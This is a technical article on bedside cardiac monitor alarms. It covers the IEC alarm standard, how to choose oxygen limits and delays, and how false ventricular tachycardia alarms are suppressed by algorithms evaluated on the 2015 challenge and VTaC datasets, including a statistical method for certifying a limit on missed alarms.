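If a classifier's errors are concentrated in certain patients, those patients bear most of the risk. A classifier that recognises every ventricular beat in 95% of patients and none in the other 5% has a beat sensitivity of 95%, the same as in the middle column of the table, provided all patients have similar numbers of these beats. It would catch 95% of five-beat runs, which is better than the 77% calculated above. But it would also catch only 95% of 15-beat runs, and it would miss every run in the same 5% of patients. Real classifiers' errors fall somewhere between fully independent and fully grouped by patient, so a developer can't work out alarm performance from a beat score. The developer has to run the full alarm logic on recordings of real VT and count the patients whose alarm never sounded.

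Other alarms depend on different beat errors.

| Alarm | Errors that can cause a false alarm | Errors that can hide a true event |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole | Missing three beats in a row at 60 a minute | Counting a burst of noise as a beat every three seconds |
| Extreme bradycardia | Missing every second beat at 70 a minute | Counting T waves as beats, which doubles the rate |
| Extreme tachycardia | Counting T waves as beats at 75 a minute | Missing a beat often enough to break the count of 17 |
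| Ventricular tachycardia | Labelling wide conducted or noisy beats as ventricular | Labelling one beat in every five as normal |

The last column shows why a more sensitive QRS detector isn't always safer. It reduces false asystole alarms by detecting small beats, but during a real cardiac arrest it's also more likely to mistake noise, such as movement from chest compressions, for a heartbeat and restart the four-second timer.

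### Assigning a priority

IEC 60601-1-8 has three alarm priorities. According to Amendment 2 to the standard (IEC, 2020), a high-priority alarm should make staff interrupt their work, a medium-priority alarm should make them rearrange it, and a low-priority alarm should make them plan for later. The manufacturer, or the committee that writes the standard for a type of equipment, assigns each alarm a priority through risk analysis, starting from how serious the harm would be if nobody responded and how soon it would begin.

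| Harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no signal |

"Immediate" means harm can develop before a person would usually have time to correct the problem, and "prompt" means there is usually just enough time. Ventricular fibrillation clearly belongs at the top left. Low blood oxygen is harder to place because a reading of 89% can be harmless for hours, while 70% is an emergency. It therefore makes sense to set two limits for low blood oxygen, with different priorities.

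*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) lists the default alarm levels in two neuroscience intensive-care units at UCSF. Asystole, ventricular fibrillation and VT had the top level, "crisis". A pause or an accelerated ventricular rhythm was a "warning", and low oxygen was only an "advisory". On the monitors in the earlier UCSF audit, a run of ventricular beats at 95 a minute counted as an accelerated ventricular rhythm, but at 105 it could count as VT. A small change in rate can therefore change the urgency of the sound.

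According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which reproduces the standard's rationale, the risk analysis should also consider how sensitive and specific the alarm is. At UCSF, for example, VT alarms were true only 13% of the time. Keeping such an alarm at high priority means that staff run to many false alarms and learn to distrust the sound, but lowering its priority would delay their response to the true ones, perhaps by minutes, judging by the Swedish emergency departments. If the rhythm can kill within minutes, it's safer to keep the high priority and work on reducing the false alarms. A lower priority is a reasonable response to poor specificity when the event develops over hours.

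The amendment defines a "clinically actionable" alarm as one that experts would agree staff must act on within the time its priority implies. A high-priority alarm that could wait half an hour is therefore non-actionable, even if it is true and the patient eventually needs treatment. An alarm about something the nurse already knows is also non-actionable. Bonafide and colleagues asked only whether an alarm led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. An auditor will get different figures from the same alarms depending on which definition they use.

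### Limits and delays under the alarm standard

The standard regulates how the equipment stores, displays and restores alarm limits, but does not list correct ones. A hospital can save limits as a preset, such as one for adults and another for newborns, and the monitor loads the default preset for a new patient. If the monitor can instead restore settings from earlier use, IEC warns that staff must be able to tell which settings it has restored. Otherwise a nurse may believe she is using the ward's limits when the monitor has restored the previous patient's.

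A default limit can also disable an alarm without appearing to. The neuroscience units' default upper limit for blood oxygen saturation was 105%, which no patient can reach. This is harmless for most adults, but too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes, so a neonatal unit that copied the preset would lose an important alarm.

Har-El's *Subclause 6.4* explains the two kinds of delay that the standard distinguishes. The alarm condition delay is the time the system needs to decide that an event is happening, including time for filtering out noise and any minimum duration required of the event. The alarm signal generation delay is the time between that decision and the sound or message. *A.1 General guidance* recommends using an alarm condition delay to check that a condition persists before the monitor sounds.

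Manufacturers must disclose delays in systems that send alarms over a network. The published figure can start when the monitor recognises the condition, so it may leave out the time recognition takes. Suppose the monitor needs four seconds without a beat to recognise asystole, takes two more to rule out noise, and the network then takes seven seconds to reach a handset. A supplier could correctly quote seven seconds, although the nurse gets the message 13 seconds after the last heartbeat. Buyers should ask for the time from the start of the event to the signal at the handset. The amendment requires testing under the maximum load of normal use, and a hospital can repeat the test with a patient simulator on a busy day.

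Another question for the supplier is whether the network guarantees alarm delivery. The amendment defines a distributed alarm system as one in which each part confirms that the alarm reached the next part, or raises a technical alarm if it didn't. A distributed information system doesn't guarantee delivery. A handset or pager that can't raise a technical alarm when the connection fails, such as the amendment's example of a one-way pager, must carry a warning not to rely on it for alarms. A telemetry ward where the handset is often the only thing a nurse will hear needs a distributed alarm system.

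### Latching, lost signals and logs

A latching alarm signal continues after the event ends until somebody acknowledges it, whereas a non-latching signal stops when the event does. Latching is useful for a ten-second run of VT, because a non-latching alarm would stop before a nurse arrived, leaving nothing to prompt a check of the recording. It's a poor choice for frequent, brief alarms like the oxygen alarms in the Kenyan neonatal unit, because each one would continue until somebody reached the cot. According to Mammone, the neuroscience units' monitors used both kinds, and VT was among the alarms that latched.

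Technical alarms alert staff when the monitor can't measure something. When one ECG electrode failed, these monitors switched to another lead if necessary and displayed a message. They sounded an alarm only when failures left them without a usable trace. They responded to noise in two stages, as in the UCSF audit. In the first, the software still checked for asystole and ventricular fibrillation. In the second, which began if noise filled 20 of the last 30 seconds, it suspended all rhythm analysis and sounded a continuous foghorn tone until the signal improved.

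In a two-week pilot, the larger unit had 303 of these complete suspensions, or about 22 a day among an average of 14 patients. During each one, the patient had no rhythm alarms. A hospital that gives this alarm a low priority because it is technical accepts an unknown risk for that time. The priority should depend on what the monitor can no longer detect and how long the patient can safely go without that detection.

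The standard allows a monitor to have no alarm log. If the monitor has one for bedside staff, IEC requires it to record all high- and medium-priority alarm conditions with their times, but only recommends recording the limits in force. A separate log for the hospital must contain the alarm settings and every change to them, keep its contents when somebody switches the system off, and prevent anyone from editing it. The instructions for use only have to explain what happens to the contents after a total loss of power. The audit described earlier needs this second log, so the hospital should require it in the purchase contract. Even a log that meets these requirements can miss events, because the monitor may stop analysing the signal while an alarm is off or paused and so can't record what would have set off that alarm.

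### When software changes or cancels an alarm

In the standard, an "intelligent alarm system" is one that makes logical decisions from monitored information without human intervention. According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.2*, such a system may take account of other alarms, duplicate measurements or the values of other variables. It may raise or lower an alarm's priority, reassess the alarm, or cancel the signal after it has started. A neural network that silences a VT alarm because the pulse waveform looks normal fits this description.

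The clause mainly requires the manufacturer to disclose what the system does, including whether it changes the volume, pitch, tempo or urgency of the sound. It does not limit how many true alarms the system may cancel. It also predates modern machine learning, since the IEC's 2003 edition already had a clause with the same title.

A general description of the method would tell a hospital very little about safety. A note in Hebrew on Har-El's page argues that the manufacturer should have to state the risk in statistical terms, which is a better approach. For each alarm type, a useful disclosure would give:

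- the share of true alarms that the software cancels or lowers in priority, with the number of patients in the test
- the longest delay that it adds to a true alarm
- what it does when one of its inputs, such as the pulse waveform, is missing or noisy
- whether staff can see that it has cancelled an alarm.

The standard's guidance recommends reporting false and missed alarms in a standardised format, such as EC57's. It also suggests that the monitor display a symbol when an algorithm can't classify the data. Neither is required, so a buyer who wants the standardised reports or the symbol needs to ask for them.

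### Which standards apply

The current version of IEC 60601-1-8 is edition 2.2, which combines the second edition of 2006 with amendments from 2012 and 2020. CENELEC's *EN 60601-1-8:2007/A2:2021* (2021) is the European adoption of the 2020 amendment. The IEC committee intends to leave the standard unchanged until its stability date of 2028.

In 2020 the committee expected to publish a third edition of the alarm standard some time after 2024. But according to In Compliance Magazine's *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards and the 4th Edition*, it is now moving the alarm requirements into the fourth edition of IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. The committee expects the first nearly complete draft to be ready for voting in late 2028. The software section of that edition will also contain guidance on artificial intelligence. A separate third edition of the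 alarm standard may therefore never appear, and a manufacturer designing a monitor now should work to edition 2.2.

ECG monitors also have their own standard, IEC 60601-2-27. According to BSI's *medical electrical equipment general requirements for basic safety and essential performance*, a requirement in a standard for a particular type of equipment takes priority over the corresponding requirement in the alarm standard. A manufacturer therefore can't use the general freedom to choose delays to exceed a specific time limit for ECG monitors, such as the ten-second limit in EC13.

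Manuals for bedside monitors usually include a table of alarm response times, often for two test recordings of a fast ventricular rhythm, each played at normal, half and double amplitude. The half-amplitude results matter because small complexes caused many false alarms at UCSF. These tests use a few clean waveforms, so they show how quickly the monitor can respond but not how often it will recognise ventricular tachycardia in real patients.

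### Choosing an oxygen limit and delay

A pulse oximeter reports oxygen saturation (SpO2), the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. The reading often dips briefly when a patient moves or coughs, which can trigger an alarm. A hospital can reduce these alarms by lowering the alarm limit or lengthening the delay before the alarm sounds, but the two changes carry different risks.

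Lengthening the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds removes alarms for dips in oxygen saturation that last between 5 and 15 seconds, and makes every other alarm ten seconds later. Lowering the limit can remove an alarm no matter how long the dip lasts. If the monitor alarms at 88% or below instead of 90% or below, a patient whose saturation stays at 89% all night will not set it off.

The combined effect of threshold and delay depends on how fast the saturation falls. The table compares an alarm at 90% after 5 seconds with one at 88% after 15 seconds, using invented rates of fall.

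| Patient | Old alarm after reaching 90% | New alarm after reaching 90% | Postponed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls one point a second | 5 s | 17 s | 12 s |
| Falls one point every 5 seconds | 5 s | 25 s | 20 s |
| Falls one point a minute | 5 s | 135 s | 130 s |
| Settles at 89% | 5 s | never | no alarm |

The patients whose alarms are delayed longest are those deteriorating most slowly, which is reassuring. Still, a 12-second delay can matter to a patient who has stopped breathing, because the oximeter reading already lags behind oxygen levels in the lungs. A second limit at, say, 80% saturation, with a higher priority and little or no delay, would alert staff sooner to a rapid fall.

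Mammone tested this change, from a 90% threshold and 5-second delay to an 88% threshold and 15-second delay. One of two neuroscience units adopted the new default while the other kept the old one. The study compared 31 days in March 2013 with 31 days in August, covering 429 patients and about 34,200 hours of monitoring. In the unit with the new default, the average patient's rate of low-oxygen alarms fell 65%, from 0.85 to 0.30 an hour. In the control unit, it rose from 0.81 to 0.90.

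The totals in the dissertation suggest a smaller effect. Dividing all alarms by all hours gives different rates for the control unit, where the average may have risen because a few patients had very high rates.

| Low-oxygen alarms per hour | New default: before | New default: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of patients' rates | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
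| All alarms ÷ all hours | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

By the second method, alarms fell by 63% in the unit with the new default and by 31% in the unit that changed nothing. If the first unit would otherwise have followed the second, the new default removed a little under half of the alarms that would otherwise have occurred. That is still a large benefit for a change in settings. The effects of the lower limit and the longer delay can't be separated, because the unit changed both together. With only one unit in each group, other differences between the units could also have affected the result.

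Mammone concludes that the new settings safely reduced non-actionable alarms, but the evidence for safety is thin. The unit had four cardiac or respiratory arrests and two other breathing emergencies in the six months before the change, and two arrests and one breathing emergency in the six months after. This is encouraging, but with so few events, the true rate could have more than doubled or fallen by nine-tenths. The hospital had already used the same settings outside intensive care with no reported harm, which helps a little, although a reporting system contains only the problems that someone noticed. The results for oxygen alarms are also counts, so they do not show how many of the eliminated alarms had required action.

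The average patient's audible alarms of all kinds fell only from 6.7 to 6.3 an hour, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a nurse with two patients would still have heard about 13 an hour. In the pilot project mentioned earlier, a ten-second oxygen delay and other new defaults were also not enough. In Mammone's own pilot data, fast breathing and high systolic blood pressure accounted for nearly half of the alarms for measurements outside their limits, while low oxygen accounted for less than a tenth. A hospital that wants less noise should start with the limits that cause the most alarms, if it can relax them safely.

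Longer delays look even more attractive in the Kenyan neonatal unit. Half of the audible alarms there lasted eight seconds or less, so another eight seconds of delay would have removed about half. But newborns can have many short dips in oxygen level in quick succession. If each dip ends just before the delay does, the timer restarts every time and the alarm never sounds, although the baby may spend much of an hour short of oxygen.

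Some oximeters base the alarm on both the depth and the duration of a fall in oxygen saturation. They multiply the number of percentage points below the limit by the number of seconds and sound when the product reaches a set value. With a value of 50, a reading two points below the limit triggers the alarm after 25 seconds, and a reading ten points below it triggers the alarm after 5 seconds. The product may return to zero each time the reading recovers, so repeated dips need an additional rule, such as an alarm after three dips within a minute.

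### Unit defaults and limits for one patient

A new default has the advantage that nobody has to remember it. When Mammone's team checked the monitors each day, the new oxygen limit was in place 98% of the time. Nurses in the same unit had also started to prepare patients' skin and replace ECG electrodes daily, and compliance with that routine was 85%. Compared with the control unit, the electrode routine did not reduce technical alarms or the share of critical rhythm alarms that were false. This weakens the case for relying on electrode care, at least in a unit with similar alarms.

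A default alarm limit has to suit all the patients on a unit. Raising the heart-rate limit across a UCSF unit to silence the monitor of one patient with persistent atrial fibrillation would have delayed alarms for patients whose heart rate should have been 80. Similarly, if a patient with chronic lung disease has a usual oxygen saturation of 87%, the default limit of 88% would trigger alarms almost constantly. A limit of 84% would suit that patient but be too low for most others.

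Limits fitted to the patient are better in such cases, but the results depend on how staff choose them, which may be why alarms fell in one unit that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed and rose in another. On Mammone's monitors, a patient's limits returned to the defaults when a nurse reset the monitor at the start of a shift, so the next nurse might face the same useless alarms and have to adjust the limits again. Keeping the adjustment indefinitely is riskier, because the patient may get worse or the limits may still be in place for the next patient in the bed. A good compromise is to keep the limits across shifts, ask the incoming nurse to confirm them, and always clear them when the patient leaves.

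The two methods work best together. The hospital can choose a default that suits most of its patients and use individual limits for the few who account for many of the remaining alarms. To choose the default, it can replay stored measurements through several combinations of limit and delay:

1. Take at least a month of second-by-second readings from the unit, including patients who had emergencies.
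2. For each combination, count the alarms per occupied bed-day and the number of patients who set them off.
3. List every alarm that the current settings gave and the new ones would remove or postpone, with the length of the delay.
4. Have clinicians review all the listed alarms from the hours before an emergency, and a random sample of the rest.
5. Reject any combination that removes an alarm that staff needed, or postpones it beyond the time they would have had to respond.
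6. Introduce the chosen settings on one unit and repeat the count.

A replay costs little and doesn't expose any patient to the new settings. It can't show how staff will respond to fewer alarms, and it can miss rare emergencies that didn't occur during the recording. The unit should therefore keep reviewing emergencies after the change and check in each case whether an alarm would have sounded earlier under the old settings.

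## Suppressing false alarms within a stated limit on misses

Changing alarm limits and delays does little to reduce false alarms from signals that closely resemble ventricular tachycardia (VT). To suppress these alarms, a developer can add a second algorithm that checks each alarm and withholds the ones it classifies as false. Any such algorithm will sometimes withhold a true alarm, so a hospital needs to know how often that happens and how good the evidence for that rate is.

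### How a second algorithm reviews an alarm

When the monitor detects VT, the second algorithm takes the last several seconds, commonly ten, of every available signal and checks which are clear enough to use. It then looks for steady pulses in the arterial pressure or oximeter waveform, which would contradict the alarm.

Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) published a simple version of this check in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* as an example for competitors. It rejects a pressure waveform if the values derived from it are physiologically implausible. It compares each oximeter pulse with a running template of the patient's pulses and checks for clipping, where the signal has hit the top or bottom of the recorder's range. It suppresses the VT alarm only if the signal quality is at least 0.9 and the pulse rate is no higher than 100 a minute.

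This check performed badly across five types of alarm, suppressing only 38% of the false ones and silencing 14% of the true ones. One weakness is that the rule tests for the absence of a fast pulse instead of the presence of a normal one. When the heart pumps poorly during VT, some beats produce a pulse too weak to detect, so the measured pulse rate may stay below 100 while the heart is racing. The quality check may not catch every such case. A safer rule would require pulses of normal size and spacing to continue throughout the disturbance.

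Another published example, for ventricular fibrillation, looks for direct evidence of a collapse. It searches for ten seconds in which the ECG and pulse rates match, followed by three seconds in which the ECG rate rises by at least 25% and the pulse rate drops by at least 75%.

Some alarms can't be clearly judged true or false, for example when the ECG is noisy and the oximeter has fallen off. Newer designs can therefore retain an alarm, suppress it, or defer it to a person. Deferring works well when someone reviews stored recordings, but at the bedside a real VT can't wait for a reviewer. The safest way to handle a deferred alarm there is to let it sound, perhaps marked as unconfirmed. The alarm should also sound when the software fails. The 2015 competition treated a program that gave no answer for an alarm as having called it true.

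### The 2015 competition and its score

The competition used 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Competitors could study 750 of them, and the organisers kept 500 hidden for testing. In the real-time event, programs saw only the five minutes before the alarm. In the retrospective event, they also saw the 30 seconds after it. The organisers scored each program from 0 to 100:

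score = 100 × (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms the program kept, TN the false alarms it suppressed, FP the false alarms it kept and FN the true alarms it suppressed.

Using a factor of five assumes that silencing one true alarm is about as bad as letting five false ones sound. Clifford and colleagues wanted to penalise missed emergencies heavily, but give no derivation for the number five. The factor is the same for every rhythm, so a missed ventricular fibrillation is penalised no more than a missed heart rate of 141. For most programs, the formula makes the effective penalty smaller than five. At a score of 80, one more silenced true alarm lowers the score as much as 4.2 more false alarms would.

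The penalty for suppressing a true alarm is too small to rule out absurd policies. On a test set with 137 true alarms and 345 false ones, such as the one researchers now use, a program that keeps every alarm scores 137 ÷ 482, or 28.4%. A program that suppresses every alarm scores 345 ÷ (345 + 5 × 137), or 33.5%. Switching off the VT alarm therefore scores better than leaving it alone, so a hospital should never accept the score without the two rates behind it.

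Those rates were available for the leading entries. In the table, "after 30 s" means the retrospective event.

| Entry | True alarms silenced | False alarms suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger and colleagues, real time | 8% | 88% | 81.39 |
| Plešinger and colleagues, after 30 s | 5% | 88% | 84.96 |
| Fallet and colleagues, real time | 6% | 77% | 76.11 |
| Fallet and colleagues, after 30 s | 1% | 80% | 85.04 |
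| Simple pulse check, real time | 14% | 38% | 45.07 |

Plešinger's team won the real-time event with hand-written rules. After 30 seconds, the top two scores were almost equal, but Plešinger's program silenced true alarms at five times the rate of Fallet's. Many clinicians would strongly prefer Fallet's for that reason, but the scores don't show this difference.

The review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winners silenced 8% of true alarms, and that this dropped to 1% "when the algorithm was given an extra 30 seconds". The two figures come from different teams' algorithms, the 8% from Plešinger's and the 1% from Fallet's. The extra time helped both teams, but by less than the drop from 8% to 1% suggests.

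If a ward monitor holds each alarm for those 30 seconds, it delays true alarms too, and that delay is far too long for ventricular fibrillation. If it sounds the alarm at once and cancels it later, staff still hear the start of every false alarm.

*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* counts 20 publications from the competition, all based on the same 1,250 alarms. VT was the hardest alarm type for the top entrants. The hidden test set contained only 45 true VT alarms, so each one missed raised the VT miss rate by more than two percentage points.

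A classifier can have a respectable area under the curve (AUC) and still miss a dangerous share of true alarms at a given threshold. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen true alarm a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, reports an AUC of 0.822 on 498 of the public recordings, but at the default threshold the classifier missed 65 of 158 true alarms (41%). Ramachandran acknowledges that this is not good enough for clinical use on its own. The preprint also labels 263 of its recordings "ventricular flutter", although the full public set has only 58 flutter and fibrillation alarms together. Most of the 263 are presumably mislabelled VT alarms.

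### VTaC, a larger set of VT alarms

*VTaC* (Lehman, Moody and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of only VT alarms. The alarms came from three manufacturers' monitors in intensive-care units at three US hospitals. The researchers took at most five alarms from any one waveform record, a continuous recording lasting 4.5 days on average. At least two experts independently labelled each alarm, using the five-beat definition of VT from the 2015 competition.

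The experts disagreed on 21% of the 5,742 alarms they reviewed and resolved about two-thirds of those disagreements by discussion or a deciding vote. Lehman and colleagues then removed 392 alarms with no settled label, 102 that the experts called uncertain, and 211 that they rejected as unreadable. That left 5,037 alarms, of which 1,441 (28.6%) were true.

The 705 excluded alarms were 12% of the total and probably the hardest to classify. A live system can't exclude such alarms, so it may perform worse on a ward than on VTaC. The share of true alarms on a ward may also differ from the share in VTaC. Lehman and colleagues argue that random selection keeps the dataset's share close to a real unit's, but only 13% of VT alarms at UCSF were true. The limit of five alarms per record prevents one patient from dominating the data, as happened at UCSF, but it also changes the mix of alarms.

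Developers train on 4,060 of the alarms, tune on 495 and test on 482, of which 137 are true. Every recording has ECG leads, and 91% have an oximeter waveform, but only 36% have arterial pressure. Version 1.1 of *VTaC* (Lehman, Moody and colleagues, 2026) adds each expert's label and raises the total to more than 17,000 recordings, most of them unlabelled. It leaves out the unlabelled recordings that belong with the test alarms, so developers can't train on them by accident.

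### The 2026 systems and the earlier best score

Two preprints from September 2026 report results on the 482 test alarms. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a score of 85.08 and claims a five-point improvement on the best earlier result. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports 83.33 and describes it as comparable with the best published system.

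Both preprints compare their results with the same earlier record, though they seem to differ on what it was. Lehman and colleagues set that record, a score of 80.08, with a fully convolutional neural network. Syed and Yasaei are more cautious because they calculated a 95% interval, which runs from 78.5 to 86.8 and so includes 80.08.

Neither preprint cites the higher score of 83.25 that *SL-S4Wave* (Wu, Deep and colleagues, 2026) reported in June 2026. The test set appears to be the same, since the paper's result for the 2015 winner's method matches the published one exactly. Wu and colleagues first trained their network on unlabelled recordings to match noisy signals with their filtered copies, and neighbouring stretches of the same recording with each other. Without this step, its score fell to 77.84. Compared with the 83.25 score, the physics-informed network gains 1.8 points instead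 of five, and the triage system gains almost nothing.

| System | True alarms silenced | False alarms suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 winner's rules | 5.8% | 62.9% | 67.32 |
| Fully convolutional network (Lehman and colleagues) | 8.0% | 85.5% | 80.08 |
| Wu and colleagues | 6.0% | 87.0% | 83.25 |
| Syed and Yasaei, before certification | 2.9% | 81.7% | 83.33 |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 4.2% | about 87% | 85.08 |

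The test set is too small to rank the last three. One more missed true alarm lowers the score by almost a point, so the 1.8 points equal about two missed true alarms. The table shows that the old rules silenced a smaller share of true alarms than the convolutional network, which scored almost 13 points higher. Most of the progress since 2015 has come from suppressing more false alarms.

### A network trained to reproduce blood pressure

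Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues tried to build the pulse check into the network's training. Their network reads the ten seconds before the alarm and decides whether the alarm is true. During training it also has to reproduce the patient's arterial pressure and oximeter waveforms. For the pressure, it supplies six numbers, such as the heart rate and the stiffness of the arteries, to a simple simulation called the Windkessel model. The model treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir that fills with each heartbeat and drains through a resistance:

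C × dP/dt = Q − P ÷ R

P is the pressure in the reservoir, Q the flow from the heart, C the elasticity of the arteries and R the resistance of the smaller vessels. The simulation adds a second resistance near the heart. It then compares the resulting pressure curve with the measured one, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

The reasoning is that a shaken electrode produces no matching pressure wave, so a network that relies on ECG features caused by movement should be worse at reproducing the pressure. Training should therefore steer it away from those features. The developers remove the simulation after training, and the network then takes at most four milliseconds per alarm on a graphics processor.

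The results support only part of this explanation. The network scored 81.71 when artificial noise and signal dropouts were added to its training data. Training it to reproduce the waveforms with an ordinary neural network, which contains no physics, raised the score to 84.16. The Windkessel version reached 85.08, but this further gain of 0.92 points is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated training runs, which was 1.65 points. Most of the total gain therefore came from training the network to reproduce the waveforms, rather than from the physics.

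The network also never predicted pressure well. Its error fell by only 2% to 3% during training, and just 36% of the recordings had a pressure signal to learn from. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues reply that the simulation is valuable because of how it guides training, but there is little evidence for that.

Their test of faulty signals has more practical value, although it comes from a single training run.

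| Signal | Points lost if missing | Points lost if replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure | 1.33 | 4.98 |
| Oximeter | 4.85 | 6.42 |
| Both | 5.18 | 10.15 |

A corrupted signal did more damage than a missing one, which is a good reason to check signal quality first and discard bad waveforms, even when a neural network makes the final decision.

### How to certify a limit on misses

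Syed and Yasaei use a different kind of network, but their main contribution is a guarantee about its decisions. They set a budget for the share of suppressed alarms that are true, then look for a policy that stays within it with 95% confidence. With a 5% budget, at most one suppressed alarm in 20 should be true. The procedure has six steps.

1. Train the classifier and freeze it. For each alarm, it gives a probability that the alarm is true.
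2. List every policy under consideration before looking at the results. The shorter list has 59 probability thresholds, and each policy suppresses the alarms at or below its threshold. The longer list combines these with 15 thresholds for a second score, which rates how reliable the signals are, to make 885 policies.
3. Apply every policy to labelled alarms that the classifier did not train on. For the official test, this calibration sample had 1,661 alarms. Count how many alarms each policy suppresses and how many of those were true.
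4. From these two numbers, calculate an upper bound on the policy's long-run share of true alarms among those it suppresses.
5. Reject every policy whose bound exceeds the budget. Of the remaining ones, use the policy that suppresses the most false alarms. If none remains, suppress nothing.
6. Set a second threshold, above which the system retains the alarm. It defers the alarms in between. This second threshold carries no guarantee.

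The calculation in step 4 is easiest when none of the suppressed alarms was true. If 5% of the alarms a policy suppresses are true in the long run, the chance of seeing no true alarms among n suppressed ones is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 alarms and 4.8% for 59. A developer who tests a single preset policy and finds no true alarms among 59 suppressed ones can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the long-run share of true alarms among those suppressed is below 5%.

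Testing more policies makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. To compensate, the developer divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of policies, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 59 policies, each has to pass at 0.05 ÷ 59, or about 0.085%. The smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ falls below that threshold is 138, and with 885 policies it rises to 191.

For a budget b and m policies, n must be at least ln(m ÷ 0.05) ÷ −ln(1 − b). The table gives the number of suppressed alarms needed when none of them was a true alarm.

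| Budget | One preset policy | 59 policies | 885 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 68 | 93 |
| 5% | 59 | 138 | 191 |
| 2% | 149 | 351 | 485 |
| 1% | 299 | 704 | 974 |

The required sample size increases if any of the suppressed alarms are true. For one policy fixed in advance and a 5% limit on misses, it rises from 59 with no true alarms suppressed to 93 with one and 124 with two.

Skipping these calculations is risky. Syed and Yasaei also tried choosing the most permissive of the 59 thresholds that kept the observed share within 5% on the calibration sample. On fresh alarms, that policy exceeded 5% in 10 of 15 runs. With the full correction, the procedure found an acceptable policy in 14 of the 15 runs, and none exceeded 5%.

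However, a longer list of policies makes it harder to certify one. In a stricter version, the researchers chose the policy on one group of alarms and checked it on another. The list of 885 then produced a certified policy in one run of 15, while a list of 30 produced one in seven of the 15. Most of the longer list comes from the signal-reliability score, which never improved the results enough to make up for the extra policies. A developer with a few thousand labelled alarms should therefore compare a few dozen policies at most.

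### What the guarantee does and does not limit

With a 5% limit on suppressed true alarms, the certified policy from the list of 59 suppressed an average of 258 of the 345 false alarms (74.8%) and 2 of the 137 true alarms (1.5%) on the official test, across three training runs. The worst run suppressed three true alarms. Because the test included so few true alarms, the long-run rate at which the policy suppresses them could be as high as about 5%.

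The guarantee covers the share of suppressed alarms that were true, which was 2 of 260, or 0.8%. It doesn't directly limit the share of true alarms that the system silences, which is the figure that matters for a patient in VT. The two shares can differ widely, as they did in the researchers' development test, which used all 5,037 alarms and three training runs. Each of the 1,441 true alarms therefore counts three times, for a total of 4,323.

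| Test | Budget | Suppressed alarms that were true | True alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 59 policies | 5% | 2 of 260 (0.8%) | 2 of 137 (1.5%) |
| Development, 885 policies | 10% | 690 of 10,138 (6.8%) | 690 of 4,323 (16%) |

In the second row, the system stayed well within its 10% limit while silencing almost one true alarm in six. With a 5% limit, it silenced 105 of the 4,323 true alarms, or 2.4%. Even that rate makes the system look better than it was, because in four of the 15 runs no policy passed and the system suppressed nothing. With the list of 59, the system found an acceptable policy more often, and it silenced about 4.5% of true alarms in the development test, three times its rate on the official test.

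The gap can grow on a ward where true alarms are rarer. If we exclude the one UCSF patient with 334 true VT alarms, only 168 of the remaining 3,520 VT alarms (4.8%) were true. A system that silenced all of these alarms would have met a 5% limit despite missing all 168 true ones. A hospital should therefore set a second limit, on the share of true alarms silenced, and ask for proof that the system meets both. Showing with 95% confidence that a system silences less than 5% of true alarms requires testing it on at least 59 true alarms, with none silenced. A 1% limit requires at least 299.

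### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, but alarms from the same patient often share a cause. VTaC has 2.2 labelled alarms per record on average. Suppose that 59 suppressed alarms came from 12 patients, about five each, and that each patient's alarms were either all true or all false. The 59 alarms would then provide only as much evidence as 12 independent alarms, and the upper bound would be 22% instead of 5%.

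Syed and Yasaei tested for this by resampling whole records, which changed none of their decisions. They treat this as a rough check, partly because resampling can't reveal a risk when a policy has suppressed no true alarms. One person may also have several records, but VTaC contains no patient identifiers, so they can't group the alarms by patient. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues call the official division of the data "patient-level", but Lehman and colleagues divided it by record, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

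A policy can also meet an average limit while a group of patients faces a higher risk. In the development test with 59 policies and a 5% budget, 2.9% of the suppressed alarms were true when two ECG leads and a pulse signal were available. When the pulse signal was missing, 7.5% were true (16 of 213). Only 6% of alarms lacked a usable pulse signal, so a hospital would lose little by never suppressing those alarms.

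The same software can perform differently at another hospital. Wu and colleagues ran the 2015 winner's rules on VTaC and on an older collection of VT alarms from one hospital. The rules silenced 6% of the true alarms in VTaC and 14% in the older collection. A limit certified on one hospital's alarms therefore needs checking on the next hospital's before anyone relies on it there. The section on monitoring after release covers gradual changes after installation.

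The two September preprints also need independent checking. The physics-informed paper has public code and an abstract published by the conference Computing in Cardiology. Syed and Yasaei plan to release their code once a journal or conference accepts their paper. They list serious errors they found in an earlier draft, including a chart of randomly generated values, a "safety guarantee" that was inconsistent with the program's log, and an "external validation" that used no outside data. They say they have corrected all of these. They deserve credit for publishing the list, but the errors are a good reason to wait until someone else has reproduced the results.

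### Testing suppression on live alarms

The 2015 competitors, Wu and colleagues, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues, and Syed and Yasaei all tested their algorithms on stored recordings. None measured how staff responded to the remaining alarms or how patients fared. Their results show that software can sort recorded alarms well, which is a reason to run a trial but not to start suppressing alarms on a ward.

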